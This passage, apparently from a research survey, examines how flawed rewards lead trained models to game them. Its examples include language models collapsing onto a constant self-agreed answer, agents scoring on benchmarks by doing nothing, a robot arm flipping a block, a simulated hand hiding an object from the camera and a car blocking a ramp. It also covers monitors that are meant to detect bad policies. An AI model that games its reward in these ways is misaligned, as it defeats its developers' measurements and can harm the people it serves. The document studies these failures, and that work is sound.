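Dividing by the standard deviation can distort a forecast. Suppose an event has a 30% chance and the model's sampled forecasts are close to 30%. Under the Brier score, a "yes" outcome pushes the forecast up with a strength proportional to 0.7, and a "no" outcome pushes it down with a strength proportional to 0.3. Since "no" happens 70% of the time, the two pushes cancel out on average and the forecast stays near 30%. The division makes both pushes equally strong, so the forecast keeps falling because "no" is more frequent. This brings back the preference for the more likely answer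 that the scoring rule was supposed to remove. However, it would drive forecasts towards 0% or 100%, so it does not explain why Levy's models stopped at 50%.

Other forecasting models have learned from outcomes without collapsing. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the outcomes of Polymarket questions. Its Brier score improved from 0.214 to 0.197, about the level of OpenAI's o1. A model no larger than the biggest one Levy used can therefore learn from noisy outcomes. Lee and colleagues warn of the opposite failure, in which long training pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and suggest preventing this by stopping early. They also point out that forecasting rewards are unusually easy to earn without proper reasoning, which makes good reasoning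 harder to train.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

The incentive to give a constant answer is strongest when the reward uses no correct answers. The model answers the same question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and each output that matches it earns a reward of 1. "Majority" here means the most common of the model's answers to one question, not the most common correct answer across the dataset.

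Rewarding a model's most common answer is sensible at first, because that answer is right more often than a single attempt. But the reward also makes that answer more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, training drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is correct. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the vote will usually favour the wrong one, and training will make it more common.

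This explains why a model becomes consistent on each question, but not why it would give the same answer to different questions. A model that solves every problem and one that always answers 0 both agree with themselves perfectly, so both earn the maximum reward of 1. No policy can therefore beat a constant answer, whereas with true labels a good enough detector could still beat the majority policy. Dymetman makes a related point about ordinary binary rewards: all policies whose outputs always pass the check have the same expected reward, so the reward alone gives no basis for choosing among them.

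Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tested this reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 attempts at each problem (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025). On two of the three sets of maths problems, training on the model's own votes matched the peak accuracy of training on the correct answers. At its best, the method roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on separate test problems.

On the third set, DAPO, which contains 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps, then fell sharply as the agreement reward jumped. The researchers found that the outputs were nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. A similar collapse occurred on MATH, one of the two more successful sets, when training continued for more than two passes through the data. The method's success on MATH therefore depended partly on when training stopped.

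Shafayat and colleagues argue that training is especially likely to find the constant answer when that answer is easier to learn than the actual task. They penalized drift from the original model, but with a weight of only 0.001. Stopping training early preserved the best performance. They recommend using a small validation set with correct answers to choose when to stop, so the method still needs some labelled data.

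*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes two outputs from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions with the same kind of reward. One question asked for the mass of sugar in a solution and the other for the maximum speed of a wheel. In both outputs, the model still worked out the correct result in its reasoning (68.4 grams for the first, a formula for the second) but replaced it with 0 at the end. It earned the full reward because all its attempts gave the same answer.

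Modifying the reward can delay or avoid the problem. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that the performance of three Qwen models trained on MATH declined sharply with plain majority voting but remained stable with its own method, which also uses rephrased questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that majority-vote rewards can sometimes replace verified ones, but says it is not yet settled when training without labels works.

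### How selective the record is

These cases cannot show how often training collapses. Nie and colleagues report theirs in a section on failed attempts, and Levy reports the 50% forecasts in an appendix. Other groups may leave such runs out. Some collapses were probably published because they make a useful contrast, since Li and colleagues and *Co-rewarding* both compare a failing reward with one they recommend. Training methods that work are also easier to publish. The models are also similar. Apart from the hospital classifier, whose model family may differ, all the collapsed models described here were Qwen models with at most 14 billion parameters.

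## What happens to the metrics downstream?

Developers still score a policy that has settled on one answer, compare it with other models and may use its answers as data. Many of the resulting numbers look ordinary, and whether anyone notices that the policy keeps giving the same answer depends largely on the metric.

### Two policies under six metrics

Of the same 1,000 pieces of code, 100 are vulnerable. The majority policy answers "no" to everything. The informed policy flags 70 of the vulnerable pieces and misses 30. It also wrongly flags 90 safe pieces and clears the other 810.

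| Metric | Definition | Always "no" | Informed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are correct | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Recall | Share of vulnerable pieces flagged (the hit rate) | 0 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and the share of safe pieces cleared | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| F1 on "vulnerable" | Twice the hits, divided by twice the hits plus false alarms plus misses | 0 | 0.54 |
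| Cohen's kappa | Accuracy beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible | 0 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy at a 50% base rate | Accuracy with the same hit and false-alarm rates on balanced data | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The majority policy comes out ahead only on accuracy measured at the original base rate. Accuracy counts both kinds of error together, so it doesn't show that all 100 of this policy's errors are missed vulnerabilities. Testing on balanced data reveals this weakness, but the informed policy's accuracy of 0.80 on that data is not what a user would see at a base rate of 10%.

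Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a policy that always answered "yes" would score a perfect 1. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem because any constant answer scores 0.5. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for choosing judges, the models or people that label other models' outputs, partly because it does not change with the base rate. For the same reason, it can't show how trustworthy an alarm is in use. At a base rate of 1%, the informed policy's balanced accuracy is still 0.80, but only about 7% of its alarms are real, down from 44%.

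F1 leaves out the safe pieces that a policy correctly clears, and it depends on which answer counts as positive. If "safe" is the positive answer, the majority policy scores 0.95 and the informed policy 0.93, so their ranking reverses.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the accuracy and $p_e$ is the accuracy expected from someone who gives each answer as often as the policy does, but at random. The informed policy answers "yes" 16% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.16 × 0.10 + 0.84 × 0.90, or 0.772. For the majority policy, $p_e$ is 0.90, equal to its accuracy. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), which tests how models recognise emotion in speech, reports this chance accuracy alongside each model's actual accuracy. The difference between the two shows how much of the score comes from the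 input rather than from the model's preference for certain answers. Kappa's weakness is that it changes with the base rate. The informed policy would get 0.10 at a base rate of 1% and 0.60 at 50%, although it separates the two kinds of code equally well in both cases.

A model that always gives the same answer scores zero on P-Pass@1, the pairwise metric from the vulnerability experiments. But a coin flip would get 25% of the pairs right if only the yes/no label counted, which is one reason to require the right root cause as well. Another check is to subtract the share of pairs that a model gets exactly backwards, which gives the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Calculated from the figures Li and colleagues report, this difference is 3.7 percentage points for the original Qwen3-4B and 16.0 for the best model they trained from it.

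The choice of metric changes decisions in practice. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 labelled responses, of which 83 broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. Judge B scores higher on accuracy (0.90 to 0.85) and F1, but Judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75). A judge that never reported a violation would have scored higher than both on accuracy, at 0.917.

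### Calibration without information

The problem remains when the policy gives probabilities instead of yes/no answers. A policy that forecasts 10% for every piece of code is perfectly calibrated, because 10% of the pieces are vulnerable. Its Brier score is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, which looks good on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst.

Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out a way of splitting the score that Murphy introduced in 1973. Let p be the forecast, π(p) the frequency of the event among cases with that forecast, and b the base rate. Then

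$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(p-\pi(p))^2]}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(\pi(p)-b)^2]}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{b(1-b)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability, despite its name, measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and equals the score of a forecaster who always predicts that rate.

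| Forecast that the code is vulnerable | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.090 |
| 44% after an alarm, 3.6% otherwise | 0 | 0.022 | 0.09 | 0.068 |
| Always 0% | 0.010 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.100 |
| 100% after an alarm, 0% otherwise | 0.052 | 0.022 | 0.09 | 0.120 |

The top two forecasters are equally well calibrated, and only their resolution shows that one of them has looked at the code. The bottom two rows treat the original yes/no answers as forecasts. The majority policy could improve from 0.100 to 0.090 by learning the base rate. The informed policy scores worse than either constant forecast because its alarms are far too confident, even though its yes/no answers contain the same information as the 44% and 3.6% forecasts.

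Siegert constructs a similar case in which six event probabilities from 5% to 55% occur equally often. The forecaster states five of them correctly but says 100% instead of 55%. That error adds 0.034 to the Brier score, slightly more than the 0.029 that resolution subtracts, so always forecasting the 30% average would score better. A model can therefore have useful information and still get a poor Brier score. It can also get a good score without any information if the event is rare, since always forecasting 1% at a base rate of 1% would score about 0.01.

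Switching to another scoring rule would not help. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that the same three-part split exists for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning any rule that gives forecasters their best expected score only when they report their true beliefs.

### How the error spreads

Once a policy ignores its input, several misleading results follow by arithmetic, often appearing first in the learning curves. At a base rate of 10%, a blind policy that answers "yes" half the time has an accuracy of 0.50. Accuracy rises to 0.82 when "yes" falls to 10% of its answers, and to 0.90 when it never answers "yes". The curve climbs by 40 points, although the policy has learned only that most code is safe.

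Once the agent labels all code safe, its accuracy on each batch equals the share of safe code in that batch. If training moves from batches with 30% vulnerable code to batches with 5%, accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.95. Even with random batches of 100, accuracy would vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, enough to look like small gains and setbacks.

Collapse also makes comparisons between models unreliable. Two training methods that both end in collapse will score 0.90 on the same test set, whatever their merits. An ablation, in which researchers remove one component to see how much it contributes, will show no effect. For example, a detector that ignores all code will stay at 0.90 when researchers remove the surrounding functions it normally gets to see, even if that context is essential. The researchers may then wrongly conclude that the context doesn't matter. If the collapsed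 models are tested on different data, the one with fewer vulnerable samples in its test set will score higher.

Accuracy by subgroup then reflects the base rates. Suppose 2% of web code and 30% of driver code is vulnerable. The majority policy scores 0.98 on web code and 0.70 on driver code, and a reader might conclude that it needs more training on drivers. Even a working detector has this problem to a lesser degree. With the same hit and false-alarm rates in both groups, the informed policy would score about 0.90 and 0.84. Recall avoids the problem because it counts only vulnerable code. *VULPO* reports recall by weakness type and finds that all the models it tested do relatively well on unchecked buffer copies and integer overflows but poorly on improper access control. The ratio of vulnerable to safe code cannot explain that difference, although a habit of naming common types could contribute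 to it.

The consequences are more serious when the policy serves as a monitor. Suppose it screens the sessions of a deployed AI agent for security incidents. If x is the true share of sessions with an incident, h the monitor's hit rate and f its false-alarm rate, the share it reports is

$$y = hx + f(1-x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta y = (h-f)\,\Delta x$$

Collot and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge multiplies every real difference by h − f, known as Youden's J. With a hit rate h of 70% and a false-alarm rate f of 10%, a rise in incidents from 1% to 3% appears as a rise from 10.6% to 11.8%. An analyst who knows both rates can recover the true rate from the reported rate y by computing (y − f)/(h − f). For a monitor that always answers "safe", h and f are both zero, so it reports no incidents before or after the rise, and the correction would require dividing by zero.

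A partial collapse has a similar effect. If the monitor passed on only one alarm in ten, its hit rate would fall to 7% and its false-alarm rate to 1%. The same rise would then appear as a change of only 0.12 percentage points. With 10,000 sessions before and 10,000 after, the standard error of that change is about 0.15 points, so the rise could not be distinguished from noise.

Youden's J does not measure noise, which is one reason to treat balanced accuracy as a guide rather than a rule. In another comparison by Collot and colleagues, Judge A caught 50 of 200 violations and raised 20 false alarms among 800 acceptable responses, while Judge B caught 40 and raised none. A has the higher J (0.225 against 0.20), but B's reported rate varies less from sample to sample. For small differences around a violation rate of 20%, B's signal-to-noise ratio is about 16% higher. In the paper's 100,000 simulated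 scenarios, selecting by balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy.

A collapsed policy can also damage later models if developers use it to label new data. It will label everything "safe", and a student model trained on those labels will learn to do the same. If the collapsed policy also labelled the held-out test set, the student will score 1.00, while the informed policy, which labels 840 of every 1,000 pieces "safe", will score 0.84. Developers relying on this test would reject the useful detector, and measuring recall would not reveal the problem because the test set would contain no positive labels.

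Li and colleagues measured related damage that did not involve a collapsed labeller. They had a larger model write explanations for training data. In one version, they showed it the correct answer first, and a student model trained on those explanations began to cite vulnerability types and catalogue numbers that had no basis in the code. A student trained on explanations that the larger model wrote unaided and a judge checked scored about three times as high on P-Pass@1. Correct labels were therefore not enough to protect the student from a flaw in how the data was made.

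### Published scores that a shortcut inflated

τ-bench, which tests how agents handle customer requests by consulting and changing a database, provides the clearest measured case of a constant policy earning a respectable score. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one based on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. The benchmark deliberately includes impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and counts them as handled correctly if the database stays the same. On these requests, an agent that never responds therefore gets the same score as one that checks the rules and refuses.

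Zhu and colleagues put the share of such tasks at 6% in the benchmark's retail section. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) later found that an empty run passed 5 of 115 retail tasks, or about 4%. It also tested the scorer by corrupting a database change in a run that had passed, and the score correctly dropped from 1 to 0. The scorer could detect a wrong change to the database, but not whether an agent had understood a task that required no change.

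The GPT-4o agent's 35% is hard to interpret when an agent that does nothing scores 38%, though these results do not show that the GPT-4o agent passed its tasks by doing nothing. An agent could also raise its score on the impossible tasks by giving up more often. The size of the distortion depends heavily on the task mix, since the same loophole gives an inactive agent 38 points in one section and only about 4 to 6 in the other.

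*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) found a less obvious shortcut in tests of visual understanding. When four leading models were given the questions from six benchmarks without the accompanying images or videos, they kept on average 70–80% of their original accuracy. For every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them.

The researchers then fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out test, it outperformed all the frontier models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model was released a year before the benchmark, so it probably had not seen the test answers. A model can evidently score high on this test without looking at an X-ray, so a high score cannot establish that it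 reads X-rays better than a doctor.

The 70–80% figure includes the accuracy that random guessing would achieve. A model that scored 60% with images and 45% without them would keep 75% of its accuracy, even if guessing alone would score 25%. The figure also doesn't show how the models behave when an image is present, since a model may use the image when it has one and rely on textual clues when it doesn't. Neither study followed a policy that had collapsed during reinforcement learning, so they support the general point about metrics but not the whole chain of later errors.

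### Correct verdicts with the wrong explanation

A detector that gives varied answers can also receive undeserved credit. Li and colleagues graded 400 outputs from the original Qwen3-4B at three levels of strictness. At the yes/no level, 138 outputs correctly reported a vulnerability, but 122 of these (88.4%) named the wrong weakness type. Of the remaining 16, nine (56.3%) relied on reasoning unrelated to the actual flaw.

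The last percentage is imprecise because it comes from so few outputs; its 95% confidence interval is roughly 33% to 77%. *VULPO* repeated the comparison with more outputs (6,560) from a much bigger model, DeepSeek-R1-0528. The type was wrong in 65.5% of the correct detections. When the type was right, the explanation was wrong in only 14.3% of cases.

| Outputs that pass | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
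|---|---|---|
| Correct "vulnerable" verdict | 138 | 5,527 |
| Correct verdict and type | 16 | 1,907 |
| Correct verdict, type and root cause | 7 | about 1,630 |
| Correct verdict and root cause, whatever the type | 15 | about 1,900 |

The bottom row includes outputs that explained the flaw correctly but labeled it differently from the record, which is easy to do because the categories of weakness overlap. Grading by type gives almost the same total as grading by root cause, with 16 against 15 for the smaller model and 1,907 against about 1,900 for the larger one. The totals agree only because two kinds of error happen to cancel out. For DeepSeek-R1-0528, about 270 outputs had the right type and the wrong cause, and about 270 had the wrong type and the right cause. These errors would barely affect a benchmark average, but a reward based on type would reinforce about 270 faulty explanations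 and discourage about 270 sound ones.

The yes/no totals are about three times too high for the larger model and nine times too high for the smaller one as measures of how often each model understands the flaw. Guessing probably explains part of the gap, since a model that called most code vulnerable would make many correct detections without understanding the flaws. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports hallucinated or causally wrong reasoning behind a smaller share, 30.3%, of language models' correct verdicts on vulnerabilities. The share evidently varies with the models, the data and the standard for an acceptable explanation.

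Stricter grading also depends on how accurate the judge model is. Li and colleagues checked three judge models by hand on 400 outputs. GPT-4.1 mini wrongly accepted 59 of them, mostly because the output named a similar or identical weakness type but explained it badly. GPT-OSS-120B, the judge they chose, made one mistake. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, a root-cause score would still have partly measured whether outputs named the right type.

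## What other behaviour does a reward leave open to exploitation?

The majority policy can maximise a success reward because that reward gives nothing extra for finding a vulnerability. Rewards can also go wrong by weighing their terms badly, measuring something an agent can fake, relying on a faulty simulator, or covering too small an area or too short a time. These faults overlap, but telling them apart helps show where to look for the mistake.

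### A term left out

When a reward omits something that matters, training gives the agent no reason to protect it. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a hypothetical robot that encounters lava, a terrain its designer never considered. The robot's terrain classifier produces a meaningless result, so the reward is arbitrary and the robot may drive straight into the lava.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compared methods in which a language model writes a reward, trains a policy on it and then revises the reward. One resulting policy, whose task was to scratch an itch on a simulated patient's arm, scored well on the reward supplied with the simulation but at one point pressed with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The supplied reward evidently penalised force little or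 not at all. The policy scored low on a separate measure of human preferences, which the simulation also provides.

The majority policy exploits the same kind of omission. In the earlier example, the informed policy is better if a missed vulnerability is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a false alarm, but a success reward leaves out that extra harm. Leaving it out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so one could also say that the reward gives misses too little weight compared with false alarms.

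### Wrong weights between terms

Suppose a self-driving car earns up to 100 points for progress towards its destination and loses 40 for a crash. A car that crashes halfway gets 10 points, while a car that stays parked gets none.

For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications and examined ten closely, writing to the researchers for missing details. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the total reward for crashing halfway through a trip and for staying parked. Seven of these nine rewards, all written by experts, gave the crash the higher total.

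They also calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Let S be the reward for a completed trip, C the net loss from a trip that ends in a crash, and p the chance of completing a trip. If parking earns 0, the two choices are equal when

$$pS = (1-p)C, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{C}{S}$$

Driving and parking therefore score the same when the car completes C/S trips per crash. With S = 100 and C = 1,000, that is ten trips per crash. If each trip is 10 kilometres and crashes happen halfway, driving scores higher than parking as long as the car crashes less than once every 105 kilometres.

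Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have favoured driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers roughly estimated a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 would.

These rewards came from research papers, and one was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Knox and colleagues also saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the trained policies. They suggest that designers had removed such loopholes by trial and error, since all eight research teams that described their process had adjusted the reward until the agent behaved acceptably. Such tuning can hide a bad reward, because further training may find a policy that scores higher but drives unacceptably.

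A realistic crash penalty might stop the agent from learning to drive at all. Early in training, the agent crashes so often that staying parked would be its best policy, and it could get stuck on that policy, much as a detector can get stuck on answering "safe". Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk but say that a designer can start training from a better policy or raise the penalty gradually to its proper level.

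In 2023, Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 experienced practitioners to write a reward for a much simpler task, as reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. An agent in a small grid had to stay fed for as many of 200 steps as possible, but it could not eat while thirsty. Of the practitioners, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from the one they intended. One possible mistake is to reward the agent at least as much for being hungry but not thirsty as for being fed. The agent's best policy is then to stay at the water and keep drinking.

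Part of the problem, according to Booth and colleagues, is that experts typically rated how good each situation was, whereas the agent maximises its total reward over the whole episode. A modest reward for a halfway stage, collected each time the agent is there, can add up to more than the reward for finishing.

### Measurements that an agent can fake

Krakovna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over. In another experiment that year, people watched a simulated robot hand and judged whether it had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it was holding the object.

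Later work found similar weaknesses in automated judges and in the rewards that come with standard benchmarks. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a vision-language model scored video clips whose camera angles hid the task's outcome. The researchers noticed the problem only when people inspected the clips. When two of the researchers rated clips, their ratings of task completion correlated well with the benchmark score on tabletop tasks such as pressing a button (0.78), but only weakly for assistive robots (0.36) and humanoid robots (0.26).

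The humanoid tasks included walking and crawling. Nine of the 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. To test whether the training method was to blame, the researchers wrote two simple control scripts. These earned comparable rewards by hopping while facing backwards and by rocking in place, so the reward was at fault. There were only two raters, and both knew the project, but few people would call rocking in place walking or crawling.

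### Faulty simulators and narrow scope

Sometimes the reward would be adequate if the simulation worked as its designer assumed. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) report another example from Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river. They rewarded agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running.

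Krakovna and colleagues argue that such cases matter outside simulators too, because they result from a false assumption about how the world works. For example, a system that manages real traffic might exploit a software bug its designers did not know about.

A reward can also measure the right thing in too small an area. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors speeds only on its highways. A policy trained on those speeds could push congestion onto local streets. A reward can also cover too short a time. If a simulation ends after ten minutes, a car still waiting looks no worse than one that took ten minutes to arrive.

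### Why a list of cases cannot give a frequency

Many of the best-known examples come from a list kept by Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind. She published it in 2018 with 30 cases, drawing on other researchers' lists. People then submitted more through an online form, and by April 2020 the list had doubled. She checks whether each entry is a clear case of gaming or just a surprising solution.

The list is better evidence of how varied gaming is than of how common it is. A designer who fixes one loophole may well have missed another of a quite different kind. Like the boat race on its own, the list cannot show how often gaming happens, because it has no count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. Contributors also choose what to send in, and they are more likely to notice a robot sliding along on its side than a classifier that has started answering "safe" to everything. Submissions increase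 when the list gets publicity, so its growth is little evidence that gaming is becoming more common.

The survey of driving rewards does give a proportion, seven out of nine, but its sample is small and covers only one field. Neither source shows how gaming changes as agents become more capable.

### Nine proxies in four simulations

Pan and colleagues designed their 2022 experiments to study that question. They trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards and then measured the resulting policies with a separate true reward. The agents worked in four simulations:

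- In the traffic simulation, the agent controlled the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, either where a ramp joined a highway or where a road narrowed from four lanes to one.
- In the COVID simulation, it tightened, loosened or maintained social-distancing rules each day. It saw test results but not the true number of infections.
- In the glucose simulation, it chose an insulin dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes.
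- In Riverraid, it controlled the plane from the raw screen image.

The researchers sorted the proxies into three kinds. A misweighted proxy has the right terms but the wrong weights. An "ontological" proxy replaces the intended quantity with a different one, such as average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with a scope error measures the quantity over too small a domain.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell? | Sharp drop? |
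|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighted | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighted | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Misweighted | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost ignored | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
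| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighted | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell under one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four ontological ones and the single scope proxy. Nine proxies are too few to rank the three kinds by danger. The categories are also debatable, since ignoring political cost could equally count as leaving out a term.

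To vary the agents' capability, the researchers mainly changed the width and depth of their neural networks, which altered the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation. They also varied three other things:

- **Training time.** In Riverraid, the proxy with too little weight on smooth movement at first improved the true reward, but longer training then reduced it. The table counts this proxy as harmless, so a reward that passes one test of capability can fail another.
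- **Precision of actions.** In traffic, the researchers rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen step. Finer steps left the proxy reward roughly constant but lowered the true reward.
- **Quality of observations.** In the COVID simulation, more random testing gave the agent better information about infections. The proxy reward stayed similar and the true reward fell slightly.

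More capability did not always do harm. In Riverraid with the shooting penalty, larger networks generally shot less and survived longer. Their game score, which was the true reward, was also higher because the plane earned points at each checkpoint it passed.

Whether a behaviour counts as exploitation also depends on what counts as the true reward. In the glucose simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues judged this result from the perspective of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, and priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At those prices, preventing a visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. Many people would consider the lower health risk a success.

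### The car that never merges

In the merging task, the designer wants short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the self-driving car by slightly slowing the traffic around it. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which kept highway traffic moving quickly but left the car's passengers stuck.

An example with invented numbers shows why stopping earns a higher reward. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 20 cars travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 speed up to 25 metres per second. Each car has 3 kilometres to go, and the stopped car eventually takes 30 minutes to cover that distance.

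| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed while it merges or waits | 20 m/s | 23.75 m/s |
| Average commute | 150 s | 204 s |

By stopping, the ramp car loses at most its own 20 metres per second, while the other cars gain 95 in total. With n other cars, stopping raises the average speed whenever each of them gains more than 20/n, or about 1 metre per second here. But a stopped car's trip time has no upper limit, and once the trip lasts more than 12 minutes, the average commute is longer than if the car had merged.

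Switching the reward to commute time would not help if the simulation ended too soon. If it ended after ten minutes and counted the unfinished trip as 600 seconds, the average commute would be 144 seconds, and stopping the car would again score better.

### How strong is the evidence for sudden changes?

Pan and colleagues call the change from merging to stopping a phase transition, meaning a capability threshold at which the agent's behaviour changes qualitatively and the true reward drops sharply. They report four such transitions, including one in the COVID simulation, where agents with larger networks imposed restrictions much earlier than those with smaller ones. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but caused political damage that the proxy did not measure. If such thresholds are common, tests on smaller models may be a poor guide to how larger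 ones will behave.

The changes in behaviour make these results more convincing than the graphs alone would. But the researchers identified the transitions from plots of reward against network size and gave no numerical test for how sharp a drop had to be to count as one. When the tested sizes are far apart, a gradual change can look sudden. The researchers also changed both the learning rate and the network size from the original settings, so size may not explain every difference. The networks were tiny by current standards, and some had only a few dozen units. The experiments show that sharp drops can happen, but we can't use them to predict where one would occur in a large language model.

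Later work confirmed that these proxies are exploitable. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used versions of the traffic, COVID and glucose tasks and repeated each training run with five random seeds. They compared the trained policies with a base policy that represents ordinary behaviour, such as human-like driving. The table gives median true rewards, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Values closer to zero are better and can be compared only within a row.

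| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.3 | −29.6 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599 | −43.4 |

In all three tasks, training on the proxy gave worse results than keeping the base policy, which supports the finding that agents exploit these rewards. However, Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the glucose task, making health the true reward and emphasising saving money in the proxy, so that row does not replicate the 2022 result. They also varied the training penalties rather than network size, so they did not test the sudden thresholds.

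Both groups found that a proxy can correlate with the true reward and still fail. In most of the 2022 tasks, the correlation was lower for trained policies than early in training, but still positive. The exception was the merging task, where it was negative. Laidlaw and colleagues found that speed correlated with short commutes when cars followed the human-like base policy, but the correlation broke down once training had produced cars that blocked the ramp. A designer who checked the proxy against ordinary driving would have had no reason to reject it.

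### Can a monitor spot the bad policies?

Pan and colleagues also proposed a way to detect such policies when the true reward is unavailable. Their monitor runs an unknown policy and compares its actions with those a trusted policy, whose behaviour people have judged acceptable, would take in the same situations. The anomaly score is higher when the actions differ more. The researchers measured this difference using either the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, and took either the average over a run or the gap between the largest and smallest values.

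They tested these detectors on 74 policies in five tasks. One of the researchers had labelled each policy acceptable or problematic by comparing its true reward with that of the other policies, and they left out ambiguous cases. The percentages below give the chance that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

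| Task | Problematic policies | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighted | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, ontological | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighted | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, ontological | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

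Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and the best detector varied by task. On the merging task in which larger networks stopped the car, the two averages were barely better than chance. The samples are also small. The COVID task has only 42 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy, so reversing the order of one pair changes the result by 2.4 percentage points.

Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F1, which makes the detectors look better. In the misweighted merging task, all three detectors score 0.824, but a monitor that flagged every policy would get the same score. Seven of the ten policies there are problematic, so its precision would be 0.7 and its recall 1.

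## When is it safe to optimise an imperfect reward?

Pan and colleagues had to train agents on their nine proxies to learn which ones did harm. Theorists have looked for conditions that would show before training whether a proxy is safe. If training might produce any policy, a useful proxy is safe only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. Weaker guarantees exist, but they restrict how far training may move the policy and require information that a designer may not have.

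### Hackable pairs of rewards

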